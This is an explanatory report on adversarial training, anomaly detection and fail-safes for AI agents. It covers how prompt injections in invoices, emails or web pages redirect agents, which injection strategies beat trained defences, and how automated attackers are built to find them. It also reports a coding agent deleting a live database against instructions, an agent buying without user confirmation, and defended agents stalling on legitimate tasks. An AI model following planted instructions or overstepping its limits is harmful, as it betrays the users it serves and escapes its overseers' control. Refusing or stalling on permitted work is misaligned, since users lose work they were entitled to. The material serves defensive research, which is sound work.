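# Adversarial training, anomaly detection and fail-safe mechanisms for AI agents

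## How AI agents fail and what the three safeguards do

An AI agent chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. It acts through tools, such as a payment interface or a web browser, or through actuators, such as a car's brakes and steering. Most software agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Agents now order drugs, move money and drive with little supervision, so developers add safeguards, including the three covered here. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks designed to defeat it, so that it learns to withstand them. An anomaly detector scores how unusual an input or action is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A fail-safe mechanism brings the system to a safe state, where it can remain without causing harm until someone takes over.

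### The agent loop

Nearly all agents follow the same cycle of observe, reason, act and update, as described in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent paying an electricity bill opens the invoice (observe), works out the payee and the amount (reason), calls the bank's transfer function (act), stores the result in its memory (update) and reads the bank's confirmation or error message (observe again). The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches its step limit. An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it observed, reasoned and did at each step.

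A classifier such as a spam filter takes in one message and outputs one label, and a wrong label does no further damage until a person or another program acts on it. An agent acts directly, so its mistakes can do damage immediately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. A coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user. The paper argues that much depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but when it runs unattended, every failure takes effect.

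Mistakes also compound. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a hundred-step task has only a 37% chance of finishing without error. Real agents can do better than this formula predicts if they repair their mistakes, or worse if one mistake causes others.

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured how often an agent corrects its own errors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted two sets of multi-step tool tasks, and a stronger model marked every wrong step and whether the agent later corrected it. About 84% of the runs contained an error. The agent corrected 19% of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained one. A larger model would presumably make fewer errors, so these figures are poor estimates for the best current agents, but they show how little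 one can rely on an agent to correct its own errors.

One error can lead to more because a language model reads its own earlier output, mistakes included, as part of its next input. Based on a manual reading of failed runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) roughly estimates that agents kept repeating earlier mistakes until the task failed in 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). The paper acknowledges that judging single steps on such tasks is subjective. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors also spread through the outside world, where later actions may be unable to reverse them. For example, an agent that enters a wrong account number in a ledger will treat it as correct when it reads the ledger later.

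The material an agent reads can also make it fail. A language model receives the user's request and the contents of a retrieved document as one stream of text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker plants an instruction in data the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, to redirect it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that an injection that may produce misleading text in a chatbot can make an agent with tools run code or send private data to a stranger. The agent can't avoid untrusted text, because tasks such as paying a bill require reading it.

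### Attack, fault and distribution shift

Agents come to harm, or do it, from three sources, and the remedies differ.

In an attack, someone tries to make the agent misbehave. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to company data. A crafted email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive information without the user clicking anything. Microsoft has since patched the vulnerability.

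Faults can occur without an adversary or unusual circumstances, as when a tool times out or the agent skips a step. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, ran two open models on 315 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, for a total of 1,260 runs. The benchmark's grader passed 587 of them. In nine of these, the agent was right to place no order but had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify the decision. The same omission could harm a patient who did need an order.

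Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built on and those it meets in use. On 20 April 2026, during extreme weather in San Antonio, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded lane. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software detected the hazard and slowed the car but still let it drive into the water. The current swept it into a creek, SFist reported in *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), and Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Although the recall concerned a software defect, the failure fits distribution shift better than a fault because no sensor broke and no program crashed. The software was designed to slow at possible floods, not necessarily to stop, and that response was wrong in these conditions.

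An agent's ability to withstand one source of failure is weak evidence that it can withstand another. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on tool failures and reworded instructions, but not on attacks. When tools failed at random 20% of the time, most models did nearly as well as before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt many of the same models more, so testing only for broken tools would have missed this weakness.

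### Three agents to keep in mind

Three examples recur from here on. The times in the table are orders of magnitude.

| | Hospital agent | Bank agent | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts medication orders in patients' electronic records | Pays bills and makes transfers for customers | Carries passengers with no driver |
| Worst failure | A patient dies of a wrong dose or another patient's drug | A thief receives the whole balance | The car kills a passenger or a pedestrian |
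| How quickly harm follows | Minutes to hours, once a nurse gives the drug | Seconds, on an instant-payment network | A second or less at speed |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the patient takes the drug | Yes, while the payment is pending; later only if the receiving bank can recover the money | No |
| Safe state | The order waits as a draft for prompt review by a pharmacist or doctor | The payment waits and the money stays in the account | The car stands still, out of the way of traffic |

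The hospital agent does work in which people already make many mistakes. Preventable harm from medicines affects around 5% of patients, and more than a quarter of the events are severe or life-threatening, according to figures cited in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025). *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) cites earlier work in which pharmacists at one children's hospital found at least one prescribing error in 81% of discharge prescriptions. Holding an order for human review is therefore a natural safe state, provided the review comes soon. Ghafouri grades errors by the harm they could do, and puts a tenfold overdose of potassium or magnesium in the top tier, which covers permanent harm and death. The same tier includes failing to order magnesium for a patient whose level has fallen below 1.0 mg/dL. No clinician has reviewed these grades, but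 it is hard to dispute that an agent that quietly does nothing can injure a patient as badly as one that orders too much.

If the bank agent holds a payment for an afternoon, the bank may owe a late fee, which it can usually accept. Errors are a risk as well as theft. In the simulated customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, where no one attacked the agent, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

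A safe state is harder to find for the taxi than for the other two, because a stationary car can itself be a hazard. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled in traffic while waiting for staff to confirm how to cross intersections with dead signals. Staff could not keep up with the number of requests, and the stalled cars added to the gridlock. SFist also mentions earlier cars that stopped in traffic over small puddles, and guesses that the slow-but-continue response to floods was an overcorrection. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

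### One payment, three safeguards

Suppose a customer asks the bank agent to pay a builder's invoice for £1,200, and an attacker has planted an instruction in the invoice file to send money to a different account.

Adversarial training changes the model itself before deployment, so that the agent more often pays the builder and ignores the planted instruction. It gives no guarantee, since the next attack may not resemble those in the training set. It also does little to prevent faults, such as misreading the invoice and preparing a payment of £12,000, because they don't involve an attack.

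The anomaly detector works during the run. It compares the proposed payment with the customer's history, and an unknown payee or a sum ten times the usual one pushes the score over the threshold. The score doesn't depend on the cause, so the detector can catch the £12,000 slip as well as the theft. If the attacker asks for a modest payment to a plausible tradesman, however, the detector may find nothing unusual, leaving only the model's training to prevent the theft. The detector also can't block a payment by itself, and an alarm that sounds even a second after an instant transfer is too late to prevent the loss.

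When the alarm is raised, the fail-safe mechanism holds the payment and the customer telephones the builder. If the builder really has changed banks, the false alarm causes only a short delay. Without a detector, the mechanism has no signal to act on, so the only cautious option is to hold every payment, which leaves the whole job to the customer.

The timing of the hold matters because, as Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) observe in *Kairos*, legitimate work and the first step of an attack often look alike until later in the run. Their monitor sits at the boundary of the isolated machine in which the agent works. If its rules don't determine whether an action is safe, the monitor holds back the action's effect and lets the agent continue provisionally. A language model or a human reviewer then releases or blocks the effect before it becomes irreversible. On AgentDojo, a standard set of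 simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%.

The safeguards' effects multiply, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 invoices contain an injection. A trained agent obeys 50 of them, the detector flags 40 of those payments, the fail-safe holds all 40, and the other ten reach the thief. Without the training, the agent obeys 500. The detector still catches four in five, so staff have 400 alarms to deal with and 100 payments reach the thief.

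This calculation assumes that an attack that gets past the training is no harder to detect than any other, which is probably too optimistic. A detector built on a language model reads the same poisoned text as the agent, so the text may fool both. Hempel and colleagues therefore treat the model that judges held actions as another possible target, and they let it decide only the cases that their fixed rules don't settle.

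### What the scores measure

Robustness is the degree to which an agent keeps behaving acceptably under attack, faults or changed conditions. To measure robustness to faults, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's success rate when tools fail by its success rate when they work, and cap the result at 1. An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. Flexibility is the range of tasks, tools and unforeseen situations an agent can handle before a safeguard blocks or stops it. Flexibility has no agreed score.

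For attacks, two measures have become standard, largely through AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AgentDojo*:

- Attack success rate = attacked tasks in which the attacker's goal is reached ÷ all attacked tasks.
- Benign utility = ordinary, unattacked tasks that the agent completes ÷ all such tasks.

The banking part of AgentDojo has 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, such as moving the customer's money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 attack cases. Code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker got the money. An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

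An agent that refuses everything in AgentDojo's banking tasks gets a perfect attack success rate of zero, because the attacker reaches his goal in 0 of 144 cases. It also completes 0 of 16 ordinary tasks, so its benign utility is zero, the worst possible. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which compares defences on several benchmarks, also counts a safe refusal as a failed attack.

Real agents can become partly inactive, and a low attack success rate can hide this. When Hempel and colleagues set their monitor to refuse anything its rules could not approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of benign tasks, compared with 85.1% when the monitor used holding and review and 82.7% with no defence. The stricter setting did not measurably improve security. Sometimes the model itself causes the inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under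 its default instructions, but its trajectories showed that it often put off financial actions whose details the user had left open. The experimenters had to tell it to act without asking for clarification before they could test the defence properly. Incompetence can also lower the attack success rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection works.

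Judging a safeguard therefore requires both numbers from the same system in the same configuration. Even then, benign utility reflects flexibility only to the extent that the test tasks require it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. A defence that fixes the plan in advance loses almost no utility on such a test. *AgentDyn* introduces 60 tasks that all require replanning and include some helpful text from third parties, such as a notice on a checkout page that the buyer must log in first. Almost all of the ten defences tested on these tasks either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Filters that screen incoming text for instructions could not distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones and reduced utility to close to zero.

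CaMeL, a defence that turns the user's request into a fixed program with strict controls on where data may flow, had kept attack success near zero and utility high on AgentDojo. On the new tasks, Li and colleagues measured zero attack success but also zero utility with every model they tried, and *AutoDojo* (2026), a later benchmark, repeats this result. Attack success alone would not have revealed the loss of utility. CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks, so the zero utility may be partly due to the set-up rather than the design.

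## Training an agent against attacks

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake a photograph of a panda for one of a gibbon. Researchers found that training the classifier on such altered photographs made it harder to fool. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) gave the method its standard mathematical form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

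### The objective

The form is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L(θ; x + a, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (x, y) is an input with its correct output, a is an attack from the set A of allowed attacks, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging attack on each input. The outer minimum means adjusting the weights to make that loss as small as possible. Each adjustment can change which attack is the worst, so the trainer has to keep searching for it throughout training.

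For images, the inner search takes fairly little computation. The set A contains all pixel changes below some small size. Because pixel values vary continuously, one calculation shows which way to move every pixel to raise the loss. A few small steps of this kind, with the total change kept within the permitted size, produce a strong attack. Madry and colleagues took seven steps per picture when they trained on a standard set of small colour photographs. Training then takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual, which is manageable for a small classifier.

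Text has no intermediate values between one word and the next, so the same calculation can suggest which word to swap, but only a trial shows whether the swap helped. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the fastest attacks of this kind at about one minute of graphics-processor (GPU) time per training sample. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool calls add another obstacle, because gradients can't pass through the outside software that an agent calls. If the bank agent from the previous section pays a thief, the trainer can't calculate backwards from the transfer to the wording of the invoice. The trainer can test an injection only by running the whole task and seeing what the agent does.

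Text also has no equivalent of a "small" change. An attacker who controls the invoice can write anything in it, so no search will cover the set A, and the worst attack a search finds may be much weaker than the worst that exists. Adversarial training of agents therefore gives no guarantee.

### Where the attacks come from

Generating attacks from templates takes the least time and compute. A program inserts an unrelated instruction into the data using one of a few fixed phrasings. This requires no model queries, and a trainer can produce tens of thousands of samples in minutes. However, the model is trained on only a few simple kinds of attack.

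In a search, one language model writes candidate injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores how far each response went towards the attacker's goal. The first model then revises its candidates based on the scores. Chen and colleagues chose this method for SecPO because commercial models can answer many queries in parallel. Their search tries eight candidates in each of 30 rounds, or 240 per training sample, which comes to about 4.6 million attempts across 19,157 samples.

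He and colleagues call search impractical for producing thousands of training attacks, which seems to contradict this, but the two groups train on different material. A SecPO sample is a single exchange, so each attempt requires only one reply, while a PIPETTE sample is a task with many tool calls, and each attempt requires a complete agent run.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, spreads the work of finding attacks over many tasks. The trainer rewards an attacking model whenever one of its injections works, and what the attacker learns on one task helps with the next. Once trained, it can write thousands of injections with little extra work. The attacker can start as a copy of the model it attacks, so the trainer doesn't need a stronger external model. But the trainer would have to keep retraining the attacker as the defender improves to follow the min-max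 objective strictly, which Chen and colleagues consider almost infeasible outside the largest laboratories. They cite one earlier attempt, ARLAS (2025), which reported a gain of only 1% against AgentDojo's static attacks.

Anyone who has the model's weights can also use gradients to generate attacks for training. These attacks tend to be unreadable strings, which a simple filter can catch, so training on them would prepare the model for attacks that are easy to stop by other means. Computing time alone does not rule them out. At one GPU-minute each, attacks on all 19,157 samples would take about 320 GPU-hours, not much more than the 288 that SecPO's main training run used. Chen and colleagues also tried a faster variant that alters the model's internal representation of the words instead of the words themselves, and found it ineffective.

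The trainer must also decide whether to generate new attacks as the model changes. A model learns little from attacks it already ignores, which is the reason for attacking its latest version, but few published methods do so. Template attacks are not adapted to the model at all. PIPETTE attacks a frozen copy of the original model, collects the attacks that work, and then trains on them. SecPO searched for attacks against the latest version while training Meta's small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. This took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 data-centre processors, in addition to the queries to commercial models. For Alibaba's larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers reused the attacks they had recorded from the Llama run. Training then took seven hours on eight H200s, a fifth of the processor time for a model more than three times the size.

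### Meta-SecAlign and its preference loss

The loss determines what the model learns from an attack. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) uses a preference loss, which trains the model to make one of two answers to the same attacked input more likely and the other less likely.

The method first separates trusted from untrusted text. The user's request arrives in one type of message and outside data in another, and the software that assembles the messages prevents text in the data from switching to the trusted type. This assumes the agent's designers know which inputs to trust, which is easy for the bank agent because the customer's request is trusted and the invoice is not.

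The training samples come from a general collection of instructions that contains no agent tasks. Suppose one sample asks for a recipe and supplies the name of a dish as data. The trainer inserts a second, unrelated sample, such as a question about history, into that data. The original, undefended model then writes a secure answer by replying to the recipe request without the injection, and an insecure answer by replying to the history question alone. This requires no manual labeling, and the undefended model does not need to be secure, because it never receives the two instructions together at this stage.

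SecAlign, an earlier version of the method, always placed the injection at the end of the data. Models trained this way learned the shortcut of ignoring whichever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the trained model sometimes returned nothing. When Chen and colleagues placed about half of the injections at the start instead, Llama-3.3-70B completed 84.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, up from 15.5%.

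The result also depends on who writes the training answers. Attacks on SEP, a set of instruction-following tasks with planted instructions, succeeded 36.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote the answers and 4.0% of the time when the model wrote its own. GPT-5's answers were good but in a different style, and the researchers think the model spent its training imitating that style.

The loss itself, called direct preference optimisation or DPO, is

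L = −log σ(m), with σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

m = β × [ (S − S₀) − (I − I₀) ]

S and I are the log probabilities that the model in training assigns to the secure and insecure answers on the attacked input. S₀ and I₀ are the same quantities for the undefended model, which serves as a fixed reference. The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the secure answer relative to the insecure one. The constant β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off. As m grows, the loss approaches zero and the model stops changing, which keeps it from drifting far from the original and losing its general abilities.

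With Llama-3.3-70B, the success rate of fixed attacks from two standard benchmarks for tool-using agents fell from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo and from 53.8% to 0.5% on InjecAgent. The paper states that strong adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises in response to the defended model, still get through.

### SecPO's change of reference

Chen and colleagues, a group with the same lead author, trace part of this weakness to S₀ and I₀. The undefended model behaves well on ordinary input, so it is a sensible reference there. On attacked input, however, it often obeys the attacker, and the loss ties the new model to that behaviour.

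The derivation of SecPO starts from the model a defender would ideally want. This model would answer an attacked input exactly as if the injection were absent, and a clean input exactly as the undefended model does. Its response to the attacked input therefore equals the undefended model's response to the clean input. Nobody has the ideal model, but its response is easy to obtain during training because the trainer planted the injection and can remove it. SecPO therefore keeps the DPO formula and changes only S₀ and I₀, which now come from the undefended model given the clean input.

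An invented sample with β = 0.1 shows the effect. The figures are log-probabilities, so a figure closer to zero means a more likely answer.

| | Secure answer | Insecure answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, attacked input | −60 | −30 |
| Undefended model, clean input | −40 | −80 |
| Model in training, attacked input | −40 | −80 |

The injection works on the undefended model, which favors the insecure answer by 30 when attacked and the secure answer by 40 when not attacked. The model in training has already learned to respond to the attacked input as the undefended model responds to the clean input.

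- Old margin: 0.1 × [(−40 + 60) − (−80 + 30)] = 0.1 × (20 + 50) = 7
- New margin: 0.1 × [(−40 + 40) − (−80 + 80)] = 0

The size of each learning step is proportional to 1 / (1 + eᵐ), where m is the margin. Under the old loss, the margin is 7 and this factor is about 0.0009, so the model has almost stopped learning from this sample. Under the new loss, the margin is 0 and the factor is 0.5. The new step has the same direction as the old one but is (1 + e⁷) / 2, or about 549, times as large.

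The old margin is high because it measures improvement over the undefended model, which did very badly on this sample. DPO therefore tends to stop earliest on the samples where the injection was most effective. When an injection had no effect on the undefended model, the two losses give identical steps. Because the difference between the losses depends on the sample, a higher learning rate, which enlarges every step alike, would not turn DPO into SecPO.

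The model in the example already prefers the secure answer by a wide margin, so it is safe against this particular injection. The reason to keep training it is that an attacker will later find a stronger one, and a model that rejects the insecure answer more strongly can withstand a stronger attack. In a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with template attacks, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the insecure answer to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

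The paper also proves that the new loss is equivalent to rewarding secure answers while staying close to the ideal model, assuming that the preferences between answers follow a particular statistical pattern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown this pattern holds for their training pairs, so the test results are better evidence for SecPO than the proof is.

Those tests measure the effect of stronger attacks separately from that of the new loss. The table gives attack success on SEP. The genetic search breeds and selects injections over up to 800 attempts per task. The trained attacker is a model trained by reinforcement learning to break the defended model, and it gets ten attempts. The defended model's training used no attacks from either method.

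| | Templates, old loss (Meta-SecAlign) | Searched attacks, old loss | Searched attacks, new loss (SecPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic search | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained attacker | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic search | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained attacker | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes help in every row of the table. With the old loss, the genetic search still succeeded against Qwen about twice as often as against Llama. A plausible reason is that the recorded attacks had been fitted to Llama, although the models differ in other ways too. With the new loss the gap nearly disappears, which is encouraging for anyone who can't run a new search.

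On AgentDojo, the genetic search had 800 attempts at each of 80 attack cases against Qwen3.6-27B. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases (7 of 80) against SecPO, 78.8% (63) against Meta-SecAlign and 81.3% (65) against the undefended model. Meta-SecAlign's training therefore made almost no difference against an attacker this persistent. Seven successes are too few to estimate SecPO's rate precisely, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the 56-case gap between SecPO and Meta-SecAlign.

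A larger test supports the same conclusion. It used 1,838 cases from DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks in a dozen fields with strong prewritten attacks. The attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases against SecPO, 45.9% against Meta-SecAlign and 50.8% against the undefended model. SecPO's training had included no agent tasks.

Chen and colleagues read the 140 DTaP attacks that still succeeded. Many presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task, and in 75 of them the agent completed that task as well. In the bank example, the agent would pay both the builder and the thief. The training pairs may partly explain why these attacks worked. They contrast an answer to the user with an answer to a planted instruction unrelated to the user's request, so they give the model little practice with injections that seem to be part of the task.

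### Mixing in clean tasks

If every outside instruction an agent sees in training is an attack, it may learn to ignore all outside instructions, including helpful ones such as the log-in notice on AgentDyn's checkout page. Trainers therefore usually mix in tasks without attacks.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model to resist injections can also stop it from acting on legitimate text from a tool. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The service sends a verification code to the user's inbox, which the agent can read. The original model fetches the code and completes the change, but a model trained to resist injections stops and asks the user for the code. The researchers found such failures after both preference training and training by imitation. They attribute them to training that repeatedly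 penalises the model for acting on text from a tool and seldom rewards it for doing so when the text is legitimate.

RAISED addresses this first through its choice of tasks. The model being defended writes small simulated environments in code, each with tools, a user's request and an automatic check of success. Many tasks can be completed only by following guidance that a tool returns. The model solves the tasks, and the trainer keeps the successful runs. The model then writes injections for some tool outputs without seeing the user's request.

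Next, a copy of the model, the student, reads each recorded run either in its clean form or with the injections added. At every word, the student must reproduce the probabilities that the original model gave to all the possible next words in the clean run. The loss is

L = sum over positions i of D( qᵢ ‖ pᵢ )

where qᵢ is the original model's distribution over next words on the clean text, pᵢ is the student's on the clean or attacked text, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The loss is zero when the injection makes no difference to the student.

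SecPO and RAISED both train the model toward what the undefended model would have done without the injection. SecPO compares two complete answers and keeps widening the gap between them even after the model has matched the target. RAISED trains the model to match the target word by word, and its loss stops changing the model once the two match. RAISED should therefore disturb the model less, and measurements on 500 ordinary questions support this. After the same amount of training on the same data, the model's next-word predictions had shifted about 30 times less with RAISED's loss than with DPO.

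With Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, RAISED cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0%, and the agent completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 84.5% before. Meta-SecAlign cut attack success to 1.1%, but the agent completed only 77.3% of ordinary tasks. With Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia, attack success was 0.5% under RAISED and 4.0% under Meta-SecAlign.

However, all these attacks were static, and Meta-SecAlign also did well on static attacks before persistent attackers defeated it. A method that stops as soon as the student matches the original is less likely to build extra robustness against stronger attacks. It will remain unclear whether this matters in practice until someone runs an 800-attempt search against RAISED.

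### When more attacks teach less

A trainer who collects attacks automatically will naturally prefer the attacker that succeeds most often, and He et al. tested whether they should. They ran two published attackers based on reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the combinations and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also produced more successful injections to train on, 7,132 compared with 4,282.

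The researchers then trained the model on each collection in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy, on attacked input, the actions that the original model took on clean input. In reinforcement learning, the model acts for itself and earns a reward only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The researchers mixed clean tasks into both kinds of training. They tested the trained models on 40 attack cases from AgentDojo with three kinds of attack not used in training: one static attack and two searches with about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the success rate of the most successful attack against each trained model. Its last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker, described below.

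| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In the first row, the attacker that broke twice as many training tasks produced a much weaker defender. The differences in the other rows are only one or two cases out of 40 (2.5 percentage points per case). PISmith's collection did better by one case in the second row, and worse by one in the third and two in the fourth. These results show that an attacker's success is not a reliable sign that it will train a better defender, though they don't prove that a more successful attacker trains a worse one.

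The researchers attribute this to repetition. An attacker rewarded for each success has an incentive to find one trick that works and use it everywhere. Both published attackers include a bonus for variety, but it applies only to wording, so the attacker can earn it by rephrasing the same trick. A defender trained on thousands of these rephrasings may learn to resist only that trick.

PIPETTE changes the reward so that it depends on the strategy behind an injection, that is, on how the injection diverts the agent from its task. The procedure has five steps:

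1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes its strategy in general terms, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A program converts the descriptions into vectors and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce them all. This set is the dictionary.
3. When a new injection succeeds, the program finds the dictionary entries that best match its description.
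4. Another language model rates from 1 to 5 how fully those entries explain the way the injection works. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the rating is the explainability score, ES.
5. The attacker receives a coverage reward of (1 − ES) if the injection succeeded and nothing if it failed, on top of the usual reward for success.

A successful injection that the dictionary explains completely has an ES of 1 and earns no coverage reward. One that the dictionary explains only halfway earns 0.5. Failed injections earn nothing, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense that is merely new. The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old entries, so an earlier trick doesn't count as new if the attacker returns to it.

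The same score can be used to test the repetition theory. He and colleagues built dictionaries from each attacker's successes as they accumulated, and measured how well these explained a family of attacks that none of the attackers had seen. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. This fits the theory, but PIPETTE's attacker had trained on a reward derived from the same score, and nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgement.

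Training against PIPETTE's attacks produced the most robust defender in all four rows of the table. PIPETTE's attacker also successfully attacked the most training tasks (70.54% on Qwen3-4B) and collected the most injections, so variety may not fully explain the defender's robustness. The researchers describe the lack of variety only as a likely cause of the earlier result.

Supervised training beat reinforcement learning on security in every comparison, but it caused a larger drop in the model's ability to do ordinary tasks. PIPETTE's full method therefore builds on reinforcement learning and adds two things. The agent first learns to check in its reasoning, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request.

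The second addition is a reward for individual words. A reward for the whole run doesn't show which step went wrong, and it is the same for an agent that gives up halfway as for one that pays the thief. PIPETTE therefore compares how likely each word the agent writes would be under two hidden instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to obey it. The reward goes up for words more likely under the first instruction and down for words more likely under the second.

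In the final tests, PIPETTE training reduced the success rate of the stronger of the two searches against Qwen3.6-27B from 70% to 5%. SecOPD, a competing method that also trains the model to act as it would without the injection, reduced the rate to 30%. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI had already trained to give lower priority to instructions from tools, PIPETTE lowered the rate from 92.5% to 10%.

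PIPETTE's 5% is not directly comparable with SecPO's 8.8% on the same Qwen model because their tests differed. PIPETTE's tests used a small open model to write the attacks, with about 250 attempts and 40 cases. SecPO's tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 800 attempts and 80 cases. The undefended model was also easier to break in SecPO's tests.

### What Google and OpenAI do

Both companies train their own agents against attacks. Google DeepMind describes its programme in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Automated attackers continuously try to make successive versions of Gemini, the company's main model, give away a user's private information. Google adds the successful injections to the training data, paired with the response that the user's original request called for. It reports that this made attacks succeed less often without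 significantly harming ordinary performance, but cautions that no model is immune.

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker against Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025), the attacker can try an injection in a simulator before committing to it, and receives a full record of the defended agent's reasoning and actions. Outsiders don't see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker should have an advantage over them. After the attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them and released it to all users. But the company expects that prompt injection, like fraud against people, will never be fully solved.

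Neither programme is open enough for others to repeat. Chen and colleagues also count OpenAI's later system, GPT-Red (2026), among the large-scale training methods that remain proprietary. Outsiders can compare only the finished products, and even that is difficult. In the SecPO researchers' own test, 20.8% of the DTaP attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 7.6% against their model. But the two models ran inside different agent software, which can affect the result as much as the training does.

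### Driving, fraud and medicine

Of the three fields, driving has the closest equivalent to adversarial training of an agent, though the attacker is usually another road user instead of a text. *CAT* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) starts from recorded traffic and gives one nearby vehicle a new path that is realistic and likely to cause a collision, given the driving policy's recent behavior. The policy trains on the altered scene, and the search is then repeated. This follows the min-max objective more closely than most work on language models, because the attacks are updated as the policy changes. In simulation, the trained policy drove more safely on held-out scenes, both altered and ordinary.

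The set of allowed attacks again limits what the training covers. A search that only moves vehicles will never produce a flooded lane like the one in San Antonio, so a policy could perform very well in this training and still drive into the water.

Most work on fraud concerns classifiers that score other people's payments. *Adversarial Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Zeager, Sridhar and colleagues, 2017) modelled how fraudsters would change their transactions to avoid a classifier, then retrained the classifier on the predicted transactions. Over several rounds, the retrained classifier separated fraud from honest payments better than one that stayed fixed. In this report's terms, such a classifier is an anomaly detector. Adversarial training makes it harder to evade, but doesn't make the bank agent itself any less likely to follow instructions in a poisoned invoice.

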